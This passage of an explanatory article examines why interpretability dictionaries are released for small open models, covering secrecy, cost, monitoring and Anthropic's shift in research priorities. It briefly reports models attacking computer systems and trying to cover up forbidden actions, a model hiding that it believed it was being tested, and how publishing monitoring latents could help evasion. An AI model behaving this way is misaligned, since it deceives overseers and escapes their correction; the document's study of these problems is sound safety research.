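Researchers can compare latents between seeds at some of Gemma Scope 2's four main depths, and between two widths at every layer in Llama Scope. If a matching latent in the second dictionary fires on the same text and has the same effect, the finding doesn't depend on one training run. If nothing matches, the original measurements still hold, but the researcher should describe the latent as belonging to the original dictionary. A claim that a latent fires on every case of a concept also needs labelled examples, because two dictionaries can miss the same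 cases.

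## Why laboratories release dictionaries for small open models and not for flagships

Researchers need the dictionaries' weights and the model's activations to compare a latent across dictionaries. Anthropic has trained dictionaries on Claude, and OpenAI has trained them on GPT-4, but outsiders have neither the weights nor the activations. Nearly all public suites are for open models with 35 billion parameters or fewer. The main exceptions are Goodfire's single-layer dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1.

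### Dictionaries that stayed inside the laboratories

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

| Latents | Share dead | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
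| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs on newer models. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. They mention the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

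OpenAI trained the GPT-4 dictionary described earlier and a later one for GPT-4o. Google's two Gemma Scope suites and its harmful-intent experiments all used open Gemma models, so they don't show whether Google has trained dictionaries on Gemini.

### Access to activations

A commercial chatbot returns text, not activations, so someone who downloaded the Claude dictionary could compare its latents' directions with one another but couldn't find out which latents fire on a new sentence. This is an obvious reason not to publish the dictionary's weights, though it is an inference, and Anthropic hasn't given this reason itself.

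Outside researchers can't get a closed model's activations, but a company could get around this by hosting the dictionary together with the model. Goodfire's Ember did this for Llama, letting users search for features and steer the model with them. The lack of access to activations therefore explains why Anthropic doesn't offer a dictionary for download, but not why it doesn't offer a hosted research service.

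### Secrets and misuse

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They therefore withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and showed text with a simplified tokenizer. The same reasons plausibly explain why Anthropic withheld the dictionary's weights, since these would reveal something about the model's size, but this is an inference.

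The decoder's shape gives the length of the model's activation vectors, $D$. A standard dense transformer with $L$ layers has very roughly $12LD^2$ parameters. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and vectors of length 8,192, the formula gives 64 billion. A competitor who learned Claude's $D$ would still have to guess the number of layers, and the formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models.

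Preventing misuse is a weaker reason to withhold the weights. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, security flaws in code and dangerous content, and an attacker might want to strengthen these. But steering requires control over the model's activations, which Anthropic's customers don't have. The danger is greater for open models, which anyone can steer, yet those are the models with public dictionaries. Goodfire addressed this danger by removing harmful latents from its Llama release.

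Monitoring could give companies another reason to keep their dictionaries private. Der and colleagues mention using latents as probes to monitor transcripts. If a company publishes the latents it relies on, attackers learn what it is looking for, although they would still struggle to test whether an evasion works without seeing the activations.

### The test case of Qwen3.8

None of these reasons applies to a large model with public weights. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first model in its top "Max" class to be released openly. According to Qwen's model card, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active for each token. The largest model in *Qwen-Scope* has 35 billion parameters.

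Timing explains part of this gap, because Qwen-Scope came out four months before Qwen3.8. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-Scope also omits the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba had already released in 2025. Secrecy about that model's internals can't explain the omission, since anyone can download it.

The open version also differs from Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, a hosted product that builds on the same model but adds image input and the option to answer without reasoning first. Researchers would need to check a dictionary trained on the open weights before applying its results to the hosted version.

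### What a flagship suite would cost

The size of the activations makes cost look like the answer. Google trained most of its wide Gemma Scope dictionaries on 8 billion tokens. Storing that many vectors from one layer of DeepSeek R1 at 32 bits would take

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 209 \text{ TiB}.$$

| | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
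|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 92 |
| Vector length | 7,168 | 8,192 |
| Storage per layer | 209 TiB | 238 TiB |
| Storage for all layers | 12.4 PiB | 21.4 PiB |

Google stored about 20 PiB of activations for its first suite and roughly five times as much for its second, though a university would find these amounts prohibitive. A team can also avoid storage by training on activations as the model produces them, as EleutherAI does.

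Training dictionaries for a flagship model would take less computation than one might expect from the model's size. If Alibaba extended Qwen-Scope to the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, with two dictionaries per layer, the usual expansion factor of 16 and 0.5 billion training tokens, the 184 dictionaries would have about 395 billion weights. Training them would take about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, 1.6 times the estimate for the existing suite. Running the model once over those tokens to produce the activations would add 8%, because each token uses only 95 billion of the model's parameters.

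The whole job would take about 720 hours and cost roughly $2,200 at the H100 speed assumed earlier for the Gemma 2 estimate. The real cost would be several times higher, because the model would have to run across dozens of cards and some runs would fail, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

Matching the width of Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents, would take far more compute. With vectors of length 8,192, a dictionary that wide has 550 billion weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens would take $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about two fifths of the compute for the whole of Gemma Scope. Training one for each of Qwen3.8's 92 layers would take almost eight times the compute used to train GPT-3. In their scaling experiments, Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the compute budget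 than the best number of training steps did, so the best dictionaries for larger budgets are even wider.

Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a thorough suite, but not for the lack of a modest one. It also can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep finished dictionaries private, since they have already paid for the training. Templeton and colleagues cite cost as one reason for training on the residual stream, whose vectors are shorter than those of an MLP's hidden layer, but that doesn't explain their decision about what to release.

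A shortage of users may matter more for the largest open models. At 8-bit precision, the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B take up 2.4 TB of memory, which requires four servers with eight 80 GB cards each. Its model card showed only 978 downloads in a month. Downloads are a rough measure of use, and Alibaba hasn't given low demand as a reason. Still, a laboratory that wants other people to build on its dictionaries has good reason to choose models they can run.

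Goodfire's work on R1 fits this account, because the company trained autoencoders on only one layer and uploaded databases of examples for people who couldn't run the model.

### Newer tools and Anthropic's December 2026 priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from the long-term goal of decomposing a model into interpretable parts and explaining how they interact, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). In the year before the update, the team moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

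Lindsey attributes the change to two main pressures. First, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, in a series of incidents, models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

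The new priorities favour tools that give quick answers about one model, and SAEs can be slow to use for this. Der and colleagues point out that even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. They tried training an SAE on the residual stream averaged over each turn of conversation. With 50 latents active per input, a 500-token turn would then produce 50 activations to read instead of 25,000.

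In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-level latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-level latents as descriptions of the whole turn 77% of the time. Turn-level latents were worse for identifying a turn among ten random ones, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary latents, which often pick up the turn's exact words. These experiments used an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

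Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines the original MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The research was done at Goodfire, which had previously built its products on SAEs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

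*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If neurons are good enough, there is less reason to train a dictionary for an open flagship, because anyone who downloads the model already has the units to study.

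A change in priorities doesn't always stop releases, however. Google DeepMind's team announced its own turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025, and released Gemma Scope 2 18 days later. The dictionaries may have been almost finished when the team made the announcement.

Lindsey's update is about research, so its effect on releases can only be inferred. Anthropic was never a major supplier of open SAE suites, so the direct loss should be small. The indirect loss could be larger. Google's second suite used crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, both of which Anthropic had developed, and if Anthropic does less of this research, other groups will have fewer new designs to train on open models.

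Anthropic seems likely to keep publishing open-model versions of its newer tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to three Claude models but released trained versions only for open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code and files for an improved Jacobian lens, with a Neuronpedia demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. The division between private work on Claude and public tools for open models has therefore continued after the turn away from SAEs.

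### Browsers, demonstrations and system cards

Outsiders can still learn something about unreleased dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues published pages for Claude's latents, showing the texts that activate each one most strongly and a larger random sample of activations. In the widest dictionary, nearly all the strongest activations of latent 31164353 were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while some weaker ones were on other bridges and tourist attractions.

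*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique, objects to naming a latent after the Golden Gate Bridge, because the latent usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge. Outsiders can therefore at least dispute a label when a laboratory publishes examples of the text that activates the latent.

Anthropic also briefly offered the public Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with this latent strengthened. Users could see the effect on any prompt, but they couldn't choose another latent, change the strength or compare the effect with that of a random direction, so the demonstration was of little use as an experiment.

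System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give conclusions about more recent models but less of the underlying data. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. Outside researchers can repeat the method on an open model, but they can't verify the result about Opus 4.6 themselves.

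### Do findings on small models carry over?

If small models and flagships work in similar ways, the lack of flagship dictionaries does little harm. The methods have carried over well to larger models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that SAEs worked on a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether they would work on a large one. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages. Some also respond to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

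Some findings also hold across model sizes. The study of how far latents' labels generalise found the same main pattern in three sizes of Gemma 3. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is true, two models could use their neurons in different ways.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour in small models may not carry over to larger ones. McDougall and colleagues covered Gemma 3 models up to 27B partly because, they argued, some behaviours and safety problems appear only in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from irrelevant steering more often than four smaller models, although differences in training could also explain this. Even within the Gemma 2 family, the latents for unknown names had weaker effects in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

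Mythos 5.2's ability to reason without writing its steps down is a more direct reason for caution about applying small-model results to flagships. A study of a small model might find that its written reasoning closely follows its internal computation, partly because the model can't solve the problem any other way. A flagship that can solve it internally might behave differently, so the study could be too reassuring about whether written reasoning reflects internal computation, which is the question that matters most for monitoring.

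Researchers could run a public test on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B by training one dictionary of 131,072 latents at its middle layer and repeating the experiment on known and unknown names. Training on half a billion tokens would take about 30 H100-hours under the same optimistic assumptions about speed, so the main obstacles would be getting enough cards at once and finding the staff time to run a model of that size.
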